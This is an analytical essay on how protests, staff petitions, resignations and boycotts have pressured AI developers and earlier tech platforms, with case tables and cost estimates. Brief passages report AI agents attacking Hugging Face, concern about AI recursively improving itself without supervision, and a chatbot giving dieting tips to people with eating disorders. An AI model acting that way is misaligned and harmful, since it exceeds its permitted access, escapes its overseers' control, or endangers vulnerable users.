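The named companies all improved between the two audits, and in the second, the unnamed companies did worse than any of them. Both audits used the same photographs, so the named companies may have tuned their software to similar pictures. But anyone could rerun the test, and companies had to change their software to score better. Few safety promises from frontier developers are as easy to check.

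### Staff as an audience

Employees notice broken promises that outsiders never see. They can also quit, and many joined because they believed what the company said about safety.

During the dispute over the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, nearly 1,000 workers at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, according to Futurism. They asked both companies to refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI soon tightened its terms on surveillance but not on weapons. Google made little visible change, and Gemini stayed on the Pentagon's internal platform. Google workers had won more in 2018 over Project Maven, a drone-imagery contract.

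The July 2026 staff petition "Pacing the Frontier" called for an international slowdown, and Amodei's September essay echoed its title. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI agreed to a limit on speed, but the essay included an offer to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face by then, so it is hard to tell how much the petition contributed to that offer.

Resignations draw attention for longer. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September, a few months after joining from OpenAI, where he had spent three years. AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and that the news spread worldwide. He left before receiving his Anthropic shares but kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford in November he called these "blood money" while admitting that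 he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the proceeds to AI safety groups. Campaigners who accuse companies of hypocrisy can expect the same scrutiny.

Coxon, a former insider whose support could have lent weight to a boycott, does not ask ordinary users to give up chatbots, which he considers useful. He told AFP that slowing AI had become a political problem that only political action would solve.

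Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier departure from OpenAI, in 2024, led to a specific concession. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although under its exit papers, leavers who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After Vox published the documents, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the restriction. OpenAI gave up very little by making the change, and keeping the clause would have alarmed employees with shares.

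On 17 September 2026 marchers in San Francisco called on OpenAI and Anthropic staff to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). There is no sign that many did. David Krueger, who runs the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, thought some Anthropic workers had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reported. Money is another explanation, since most of them cannot sell the bulk of their shares until 2027. Some may also stay because they think a careful company needs careful people.

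### Why protesters chose Anthropic

Anthropic ranked first in each of the first three safety indexes, yet by the end of 2026 it was the main target of the protests. Futurism (*Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*), Financial Express (*'Stop AI Race'*, 2026), Africanews and IBTimes UK describe how the protests narrowed their focus to the company.

| Date in 2026 | Companies visited | Size | Main demand |
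|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Nearly 200 | Promise to pause if the others do |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | About 400 | The same promise |
| 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic | Dozens | Pause until stronger safeguards and international rules exist |
| 19 November | Anthropic | More than 100 | Ban recursive self-improvement |

After the July march, Stop the AI Race said it would be at Anthropic's door every day until the company met its demands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026). One protester there, Hunter Glenn, was a copywriter whose employer laid him off soon after it started using AI tools. He said he worried more about civilisation than about jobs.

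The November date was the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Coxon and Kokotajlo spoke at the first of two rallies. At the second, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance, and police arrested four of them at the building owner's request, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Four days later Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside the building, which was in its tenth day on 2 December, according to Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026).

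The activists' main reason for targeting Anthropic is that it agrees with them about the danger but continues to develop AI. Its institute wrote in June that slowing down would probably be good if doing so did not just let the least careful developers catch up (The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ* (2026)). Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe. It disclosed in the same filing that its technology had passed a threshold calling for precautions against self-improvement, according to Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. Coxon said Anthropic was one of the few organisations that might achieve such self-improvement by 2027. People who want AI to advance faster have also attacked the company, signing a statement that called it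 disingenuous about safety.

Anthropic's safety image only partly explains why protesters target it. The share sale had already drawn media attention to the company, and OpenAI has also faced marches and a much larger boycott. Callender has protested outside OpenAI before and plans to take the same demand there next. But the safety image lets protesters quote Anthropic's own words on their signs, which they could hardly do with a company that plays down the risk.

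TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes eight conditions Callender set, any one of which would end his strike. Four concern his judgement, his health or outside events, such as a long collapse of public infrastructure. Two others depend on governments, one on a ratified treaty halting AI development and one on executive action in California or Washington against recursive self-improvement. Anthropic could meet only the remaining two on its own.

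One of these is to stop all AI research and training and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty with China. Eighty per cent of a year's revenue and of Anthropic's cash after the share sales is roughly $254 billion, which is about 85,000 times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025 and a larger loss than any campaign can threaten.

The other is to print a warning on every product under the heading "AI might kill everyone". This would take a day's work, and the prospectus had already given investors a similar warning. The cost would be lost sales. Losing 1% of sales would cost Anthropic about $680 million a year, and companies that sell to cautious banks would probably fear a larger loss. Callender told followers it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to fast for 40 days or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike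 outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Guido Reichstadter, who later helped lead the November sit-in, fasted outside the same building for 30 days in 2025. The press covered him and Anthropic did not respond, according to Morgan's (2026) *Inside the AI resistance*.

Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment on the new strike either. The closest thing to a reply was Amodei's long post of 25 November, which rebutted rival executives who had accused him of wanting to hand human decisions to AI. He called that idea absurd and conceded that recursive self-improvement might need limits and that leaving it to Claude alone would not be safe, but he did not say where the limits should be (Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l’IA* (2026)).

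Five days later he announced something more substantial. Until January, every new model will get six extra weeks of work on its values and behaviour before large-scale training, and the company has moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards (Dima, 2026, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*). Anthropic may extend the measure if it finds the results unsatisfactory. By the earlier formula, a six-week delay costs about $8 billion over a year in which the run rate would otherwise have risen by $70 billion. The true cost is probably lower, because some work can continue during the extra weeks.

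The company slowed down although no rival had agreed to do the same, an exception to the rule that nobody slows down alone. Amodei said no incident inside the company had prompted the decision. The hunger strike is an unlikely cause, because a company does not reassign 100 people and rearrange its training schedule in a week. Months of pressure from staff, evaluators and marchers could have mattered more, as could Amodei's own views, which he had published in September.

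### Whether punishing broken promises produces fewer of them

Attacking companies for breaking promises may discourage them from making any. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this argument about advertisements that attacked safety frameworks and quoted AI executives on the risk of catastrophe. The author, who had worked on cage-free campaigns, thought executives should speak openly about the danger and that using their statements against them would give them a reason to stop. The author also thought companies would learn to improve their image rather than their conduct.

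A little algebra shows when this happens. Let g be the trust a company gains by making a promise, k the chance that it will fail to keep it, H the damage if it fails, and s the damage it suffers for promising nothing. Promising pays when

g − kH > −s, which means k < (g + s) ÷ H

The sums below are invented.

| Trust gained (g) | Damage from silence (s) | Damage from a broken promise (H) | Highest risk of failure the company will accept |
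|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $0 | $1bn | 10% |
| $100m | $0 | $2bn | 5% |
| $100m | $100m | $2bn | 10% |
| $100m | $300m | $2bn | 20% |

When campaigners double the punishment for broken promises, a company will accept only half the risk of breaking one. It drops the hardest promises first because they are the most likely to fail. Heavier punishment also makes companies more likely to keep the promises they do make, so campaigners get fewer but more reliable promises. Penalizing companies for staying silent brings the hard promises back.

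Some companies in other industries keep quiet about their commitments. The climate consultancy South Pole reported in 2022 that nearly a quarter of the companies it surveyed with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. By contrast, *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), a study of 221 boycotts, found that targeted companies responded by issuing more claims about their good deeds.

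Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause is the obvious example among AI developers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that includes a less noticed example. When California gave safety frameworks legal force, Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own policy. Calvin calls this framework weaker than the policy, which no court enforces, and says it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

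Amodei answered with his own list, including Anthropic's support for SB 53, its delay of the Mythos model and its clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepted that the company had made substantial sacrifices in these cases. Most of Calvin's complaints, such as the one about a plan to spend $500 billion on computing, concern conduct that conflicts with Anthropic's image but doesn't break a promise. A company cannot avoid such criticism by promising less unless it also gives up the image.

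One reader of the forum post objected that if executives believe their product might cause a catastrophe, the public has a right to know and to ask why they are building it. Another thought AI executives valued their place in the debate too much to fall silent, and that one group could praise a company while another attacked it. The author replied that calling cage-free reforms a sham had only helped persuade people that the reforms were meaningless, and the second reader conceded the point.

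Three years later, that reader's first prediction looks right. Amodei and Altman talk about the dangers more than they did, despite the protests. The research on hypocrisy also suggests that candour is safer than executives may fear, since people forgave those who admitted their failings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found share prices fell less after an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

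A developer that stays silent about safety may get an F in a safety index, however, but the penalty appears to be small. Of the five leading American developers, xAI has the worst safety grade, yet marchers who visited it in March left it off the routes of the next three protests in the table. Anthropic has a better record but drew more protesters.

Disclosure laws can stop companies from staying silent, but only about the subjects the laws cover. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies' filings with American securities regulators. In half the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk, before or after the incident. Filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the press, because the rules require companies to report what matters to investors. Companies themselves reported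 fewer than 2% of the incidents. Disclosure rules can still change behaviour. Injuries fell at American mines after a 2010 law required operators to include their safety records in financial reports, even though the records were already public.

In August 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen accused AI companies of "staggering and disgusting" hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026)). On the forum author's view, this is a mistake because it punishes companies for a useful warning. Public Citizen also condemned the whole industry, although Anthropic and OpenAI's president had funded opposite sides of the fight over regulation. If campaigners give no credit for that difference, neither company gains anything by supporting stricter regulation.

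But Public Citizen objected to the lobbying, which a company cannot hide by keeping quiet about cyberattacks. US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying every quarter. A company has the strongest incentive to go silent when the evidence against it is something it chose to publish, such as a safety framework or an executive's frank interview. It has fewer ways to answer a charge without changing its conduct when the evidence comes from mandatory disclosures or outsiders' own research.

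## Compare with earlier campaigns against technology platforms

Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook are a closer comparison for OpenAI or Anthropic than supermarkets are, because they too are few, rich and hard for customers to leave. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, are also frontier developers. Campaigners have pressed these companies since about 2010, long enough to see which concessions lasted.

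### Greenpeace and the coal behind Facebook

In 2010 Facebook announced a data centre in Prineville, Oregon, where the local utility burned mostly coal. Greenpeace responded with a campaign on Facebook called "Unfriend Coal". About 700,000 users joined, and in April 2011 they left some 80,000 comments on a single post in one day. Facebook did not move the Oregon data centre, but in December 2011 it agreed to favour places with clean electricity when choosing sites for new ones, and Greenpeace ended the campaign.

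Facebook's promise was fairly cheap to keep. The company used about 532 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2011. Assuming renewable power cost an extra cent per kilowatt-hour, switching entirely would have added $5.3 million a year, or 0.14% of Facebook's revenue. Wind and solar power then became much cheaper, and long-term contracts protected buyers from rising prices.

Greenpeace moved on to Apple, Amazon and Microsoft in April 2012. Apple disputed Greenpeace's estimate of how much electricity its North Carolina data centre used, but a month later it promised to run the site entirely on renewable energy. Apple had announced a large solar farm there before the campaign began, so Greenpeace may only have sped up Apple's plans. Amazon, whose data centres served other businesses rather than the public, made no such promise until late 2014.

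Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon have all since said they buy as much renewable electricity in a year as they use. That standard still allows a data centre to run on gas at night, and the growth of AI has made this gap more important. Google's emissions in 2023 were 48% higher than in 2019. In August 2025 Louisiana regulators approved three gas-fired power plants, mainly to supply a Meta data centre. The standard Greenpeace won covered the kind of power the companies bought and did not limit how much they used.

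### Google and the Pentagon, 2018 and 2026

In March 2018 reporters revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work, and a dozen resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The concession was narrow, since Google planned to keep working with the military on cybersecurity and search and rescue, as Gizmodo reported.

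A Google executive had told staff that the Maven contract was worth only $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that the company's sales staff expected $15 million over the first 18 months and wrote that the budget would grow to $250 million a year. They also linked Maven to a cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Google dropped out of the bidding for that contract in October 2018, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications.

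How much Google gave up depends on which work is counted. The first contract was worth about 0.01% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, and the expected later work about 0.2%. Adding the whole cloud contract, which Google might well have lost anyway, brings the total to about 1%. The 4,000 who signed were fewer than one in twenty employees, but they included AI specialists whom Google's rivals wanted to hire.

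The Pentagon gave the work to other companies, and Palantir now runs much of it. Google's promise lasted until February 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that the company removed the promise from its principles and two senior executives cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Hours earlier, more than 600 employees had signed a request that chief executive Sundar Pichai refuse, including over 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The contract says that Google's models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*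 reports that Google cannot veto lawful military decisions and must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. A lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI said that the wording on surveillance and weapons did not bind the Pentagon.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why Google staff had less power in 2026 than in 2018. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Years of layoffs had made workers more cautious. After Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to a former employee who resigned over the project. Some staff did not know about the 2026 letter. About 1,000 people eventually signed it, roughly 0.5% of a workforce that had more than doubled since 2018.

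Nolan also mentions the legal and business risks of refusing. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk two months earlier, and nobody had threatened Google with anything like that in 2018. In the decision rule, the official punishment for refusing had therefore gone from nothing to something substantial. Such contracts, reportedly worth up to $200 million, were tiny for Google both times.

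The staff who objected most strongly could still leave. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the contract from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that powerful people and institutions failed to keep their promises on AI ethics under pressure. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. Google kept both contracts.

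Maven still influences how people think about staff protests. Organisers interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) named it as an inspiration. But *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) points out that there is little research, beyond individual stories, on whether employees' ethical concerns keep AI companies out of military work. In the best-known of these stories, Maven, Google has since returned to military work.

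### Project Nimbus, a contract written with protests in mind

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Hundreds of their employees have since demanded that the companies withdraw, arguing that the technology helps Israel's military occupation of Palestinian territory. The companies say that Nimbus is not meant for military work. In April 2024 workers held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California, and the company fired about 50 people.

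The money at stake does not explain the refusal. If the two companies split the money equally over seven years, Google receives about $86 million a year, or 0.03% of Alphabet's 2021 revenue. Cage-free eggs cost McDonald's about the same share of its sales.

The contract was a bigger obstacle. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), it forbids the companies to deny service to particular government bodies or to end service because of a boycott. A company that gave in to protesters would break its agreement with a foreign government, and other governments would notice. The Israeli officials who wrote those terms had evidently expected protests, and perhaps had Maven in mind.

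Microsoft, which had no part in Nimbus, offers a useful contrast. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft staff had been protesting for more than a year. In September the company cut the unit off from some of its cloud and AI services, saying that mass surveillance of civilians broke its terms. It kept its other Israeli contracts and also fired several of the protesters. Microsoft had kept the right to refuse service, and campaigners had evidence of a specific breach, so it could stop supporting the surveillance without dropping the customer.

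### Two products that cost little to shelve

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon had been selling its face recognition product, Rekognition, to American police forces with little publicity, and demanded that the company stop. Amazon earned almost nothing from these sales. One sheriff's office in Oregon reportedly paid about $7 a month for its searches.

Amazon refused campaigners' demands over Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for two years. The ACLU showed that Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with arrest photographs. Employees and AI researchers wrote letters of protest, and Raji and Buolamwini's audit exposed the software's errors on darker-skinned women. In 2019, a shareholder proposal to ban sales to governments won 2.4% of the vote, and a proposal to study the risks won about 27%.

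In May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and millions of Americans protested. Three technology companies then restricted their face-recognition businesses within four days, a faster cascade than any among grocers. IBM said on 8 June that it was leaving the business. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year on 10 June, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell face recognition to American police until a federal law governed it.

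Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021 and has kept it. In 2024 a government inventory showed the FBI was using Rekognition, but Amazon said the suspension covered only face matching in criminal investigations. Police forces could also buy from Clearview AI, a smaller, little-known company with no other customers to worry about.

Apple gave in much faster. On 5 August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known images of child sexual abuse. If a phone found about 30 matches, Apple staff would review them and could report the owner. Security researchers and more than 90 civil liberties groups warned that governments would order Apple to search for other things, such as banned political images. Apple delayed the plan within a month and cancelled it in December 2022.

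Dropping the plan to scan for images of child sexual abuse did not reduce Apple's sales, because Apple had not launched the feature. Keeping the plan would have damaged Apple, which advertised its phones as private. But in December 2024, people whose childhood abuse appears in such images sued Apple for more than $1.2 billion for failing to look for them. When two groups make opposing demands of a company, the one that objects to a change will often find the company easier to persuade.

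### The advertisers' boycott of Facebook

In June 2020 a group of civil rights and advocacy organisations launched Stop Hate for Profit. According to Fortune (2020), they included the Anti-Defamation League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and Common Sense. They asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July and asked Facebook to take ten steps against hate speech, including appointing a senior civil rights executive and removing groups devoted to white supremacy.

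More than 1,000 of Facebook's over 9 million advertisers joined the boycott, among them Unilever, Verizon and Honda. The New York Times' *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* gives estimates from Pathmatics, a firm that tracks advertising. The 100 biggest spenders of early 2020 spent $221.4 million from 1 to 29 July, $30 million less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier. Nine of the 2020 group had publicly joined the boycott, and they cut their spending from $26.2 million to about $0.5 million.

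Thirty million dollars is roughly what Facebook earned in three hours that summer. Its quarterly results show no obvious damage either:

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2019 | $17.7bn | 29% |
| April–June 2020 | $18.7bn | 11% |
| July–September 2020 (boycott in July) | $21.5bn | 22% |
| July–September 2021 | $29.0bn | 35% |

For the quarter before the boycott, Facebook (2020) reported its weakest growth in the table, because companies had cut their advertising when the pandemic began. Facebook's next results showed that growth doubled in the quarter that contained the boycott. The last figure comes from Facebook's *Announces New Financial Reporting Segment Structure Beginning in Fourth Quarter 2021* (2021). Fortune (2020) noted that growth in the boycott quarter was still seven percentage points lower than a year before. Blaming the boycott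 for that whole gap would put its cost at $1.2 billion, about 40 times the measured fall among the biggest advertisers, so the pandemic is a far more likely cause.

If Facebook's top 100 advertisers had all boycotted it for the whole of July, it would have lost only about 5% of the quarter's revenue. Facebook's finance chief said that these advertisers supplied about 16% of quarterly revenue, according to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020). MarTech's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?* put their share at only 6%, which would have made the loss about 2%.

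Facebook's shares fell 8% on the day Unilever joined the boycott, cutting the company's value by $56 billion, but reached a record by the end of July. Mark Zuckerberg told staff that he would not change policy because of "a threat to a small percent of our revenue". Facebook still met some of the easier demands. It created the civil rights post, agreed to outside checks on its figures for removing hateful posts, and banned Holocaust denial that October. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The advertisers had returned long before, so Meta had little to fear from them.

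### Tesla Takedown

Tesla is a different kind of company, but Elon Musk runs both it and xAI. In February 2025 protesters began gathering outside Tesla showrooms because Musk was leading the Trump administration's drive to cut the federal government. They urged owners to sell their cars and investors to sell their shares. At the end of March they protested at more than 200 places on a single day.

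Tesla delivered 13% fewer cars in the first quarter of 2025 than a year before, and 9% fewer over the whole year. In Europe its sales fell by about a quarter, although Europeans bought more electric cars overall. At least four other things were happening at the same time:

- Tesla stopped production lines at all its car factories early in the year to switch to a new version of the Model Y, its best-selling car.
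- Chinese rivals such as BYD were selling cheaper electric cars.
- An American tax credit for electric cars ended on 30 September, so buyers hurried to purchase before then. Tesla's deliveries rose 7% in the third quarter and fell 16% in the fourth.
- Musk's own politics were driving customers away without any help from protesters.

Four economists at Yale compared Tesla sales in Democratic and Republican counties and estimated that Tesla would have sold 67–83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 if Musk had stayed out of partisan politics. The protests started in the last three months of that period, so most of the loss came before them. They may have added to it later, but the study does not separate customers whom protesters persuaded from those who had read Musk's posts.

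In April, after Tesla reported that its quarterly profit had fallen 71%, Musk told investors he would spend much less time on government work. He left the government at the end of May. The protesters could reasonably claim some credit, but his appointment was legally limited to 130 days and was about to expire. In November Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for him worth up to $1 trillion.

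### The cases against the decision rule

The table compares the cases, using the cost estimates given above. Google's two disputes with its staff over the Pentagon have separate rows.

| Campaign | Demand | Cost of conceding | Who applied the pressure | Outcome then | Outcome now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace, 2010–12 | Renewable power for data centres | About 0.1% of Facebook's revenue | Greenpeace and Facebook users | Facebook and Apple agreed | Renewable purchases match use, but utilities are building gas plants for AI |
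| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and do no weapons work | 0.01% of Alphabet's revenue, perhaps 1% later | Staff | Google agreed | Google withdrew the promise in 2025 |
| Amazon face recognition, 2018–20 | Stop sales to police | Almost nothing | Civil liberties groups, researchers, staff | Refused for two years, then paused | Pause continues |
| Stop Hate for Profit, 2020 | Ten steps against hate speech | Small for some steps, large for strict moderation | Civil rights groups and advertisers | Facebook took the cheaper steps | Meta loosened its rules in 2025 |
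| Apple photo scanning, 2021 | Drop the plan | Nothing in sales | Privacy groups and security researchers | Apple delayed it in a month, then cancelled | Still cancelled |
| Project Nimbus, from 2021 | End the contract | 0.03% of Alphabet's revenue, plus a broken contract | Staff | Refused | Contract continues |
| Tesla Takedown, 2025 | Musk to leave government | Nothing for Tesla, a good deal for Musk | Protesters and car owners | Musk left in May | Musk still runs Tesla |
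| Google's classified contract, 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon | Up to $200m, plus possible punishment | Staff | Refused | Contract continues |

No company in the table gave up a significant part of its main business. Facebook took the steps it could afford and kept control over what people could post. The demands that companies met in full were cheap and specific, and the companies could show that they had met them. So the rule is a reasonably good guide to what campaigners should not expect.

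The revenue at stake is less useful for predicting which demands will succeed among those that would sacrifice little revenue. Nimbus and Google's classified contract each brought in a smaller share of revenue than the work Google gave up over Maven, yet Google kept both. Adding the risk of angering a government explains both refusals, but it is easy to find an extra factor after seeing the result. The Microsoft case is a useful check because Microsoft was free to withdraw and partly withdrew under similar pressure.

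Amazon is a difficult case for another reason. The demand was as easy to meet in 2018 as in 2020, and campaigners had good evidence from the start. The chance of serious damage to the company jumped in 2020, when the whole country was arguing about the police. A campaign could not have planned that, but the ACLU had spent two years making sure people knew which product to ask about.

Tesla Takedown fits the rule worst, because the rule assumes that whoever can grant the demand also bears the damage. Tesla may have lost more sales than any other company discussed here, but it could not grant the demand because the decision was Musk's. He owned only about an eighth of Tesla's shares, so other shareholders bore most of the losses from his politics. The same problem could arise at xAI, where he also makes the decisions.

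The eight disputes in the table are also a poor sample because they are all famous. A campaign that failed quietly in its first month would not be included, and the people who estimated cost and damage already knew how each dispute ended.

### A study of 43 contests over AI

Pi and colleagues tried to be more systematic. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two earlier academic collections and from the news, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and stopped at 43, when new cases no longer added to their categories. Three researchers coded the cases and settled disagreements on 12 of them by looking for more evidence.

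They sort the ways that companies and authorities resist into six kinds:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday, which sells hiring software, said that employers made the decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Cruise, a robotaxi company, at first left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Limit who can object | The Nimbus contract stops Google from withdrawing its services |
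| Defend the system | Boris Johnson called a formula for grading British school-leavers "robust" |
| Keep the evidence secret | Idaho said its formula for disability benefits was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or late | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers and carried on |

In their account, success depended on five conditions. Campaigners did better when they could trace a concrete harm to a particular decision, formed broad and visible coalitions, and connected single incidents to a wider pattern. It also helped if the target had an easy alternative and a court or regulator could enforce the result. Strength in one condition could not make up for weakness in another. Four cases that met several conditions at once, including the British grading formula and a chatbot that gave dieting tips to people with eating disorders, all ended within a year.

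Idaho shows how long the other kind can take. When the state would not reveal its formula, people whose benefits it had cut switched to arguing that they had been denied a fair chance to appeal. They won a settlement in 2017, but Idaho still had not fully carried it out by 2026. For campaigns against AI developers, this suggests asking for a right to check before asking for a particular result. Pi and colleagues similarly advise that, for harms that have not happened yet, campaigners may gain more by collecting evidence and winning procedural safeguards than by demanding that a company withdraw its system at once.

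Their case list also allows a rough test of the pattern in the platform campaigns. In 16 of the 43 cases, the target dropped the system or feature, at least for a time. Seven of those targets were governments or school authorities. Only three were large technology companies, and none gave up anything central. Apple dropped photo scanning, Google left Project Maven, and Facebook paused an unreleased version of Instagram for children.

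The open letter of March 2023 and Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike in 2025, two of the 43 disputes, called on AI developers to pause. Pi and colleagues found no more than a symbolic response to either. The authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books won their settlement because copyright law let them bring their claim before a judge.

These counts are not success rates, because Pi and colleagues chose cases to cover as many kinds of dispute as possible, and they acknowledge that public sources favour the high-profile ones. They also derived the five factors from the same cases the factors are supposed to explain, so the factors would need testing on new disputes. They don't follow every case to the end, either. Their entry on Maven stops with Google's 2018 principles and counts the case as resolved that year, although they warn that victories are often reversible. The paper also dates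 Apple's cancellation a year too late.

### How frontier developers differ

Facebook earned 99% of its revenue from advertising in the quarter of the boycott. Most of its millions of advertisers were small businesses with few other places to advertise, so losing the famous brands hardly affected its revenue. Anthropic has far fewer customers, and its five largest supply about a quarter of its revenue, a bigger share than Facebook's hundred largest advertisers supplied even by Facebook's own figure. A few large customers could therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue far more by leaving than the 1,000 boycotting brands reduced Facebook's.

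They have less reason to, though. An advertiser and its customers could both see its name beside a hateful post, while a bank's customers seldom know whose model it uses. OpenAI falls in between. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives brands a reason to care what else the chatbot tells people. Advertising pays for the AI at Google and Meta, so Stop Hate for Profit is probably the best guide to how those two would respond to a boycott.

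Frontier developers also depend more on a small number of people. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) attributes AI researchers' bargaining power to high demand and limited supply, citing Maven as an example. That power is only useful if researchers act together and have somewhere else to go. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they won within days. A researcher who left Google in 2026 over military work could find few leading American developers other than Anthropic that had refused the same terms. Researchers' scarcity may not last either. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already making it harder to organise the kind of protest that ended Maven.

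The largest difference is that OpenAI depends on outside money, and none of the platform campaigns tested pressure on a company that does. Facebook made an operating profit of $8 billion in the quarter of the boycott, so it could wait for the advertisers to come back. OpenAI is still losing money and must keep raising more from investors.

A better precedent comes from coal mining. From about 2014, campaigners in Australia pressed banks and insurers not to back a huge mine that the Indian company Adani planned in Queensland, and dozens said they would not. In 2018 Adani said it would pay for the mine itself and start at a fraction of the planned size. The mine opened in 2021. The refusals shrank and delayed the project but could not stop an owner with its own money. Anthropic has been in a similar position since its share sale, but OpenAI will not be until it has finished its funding round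 or sold shares to the public.
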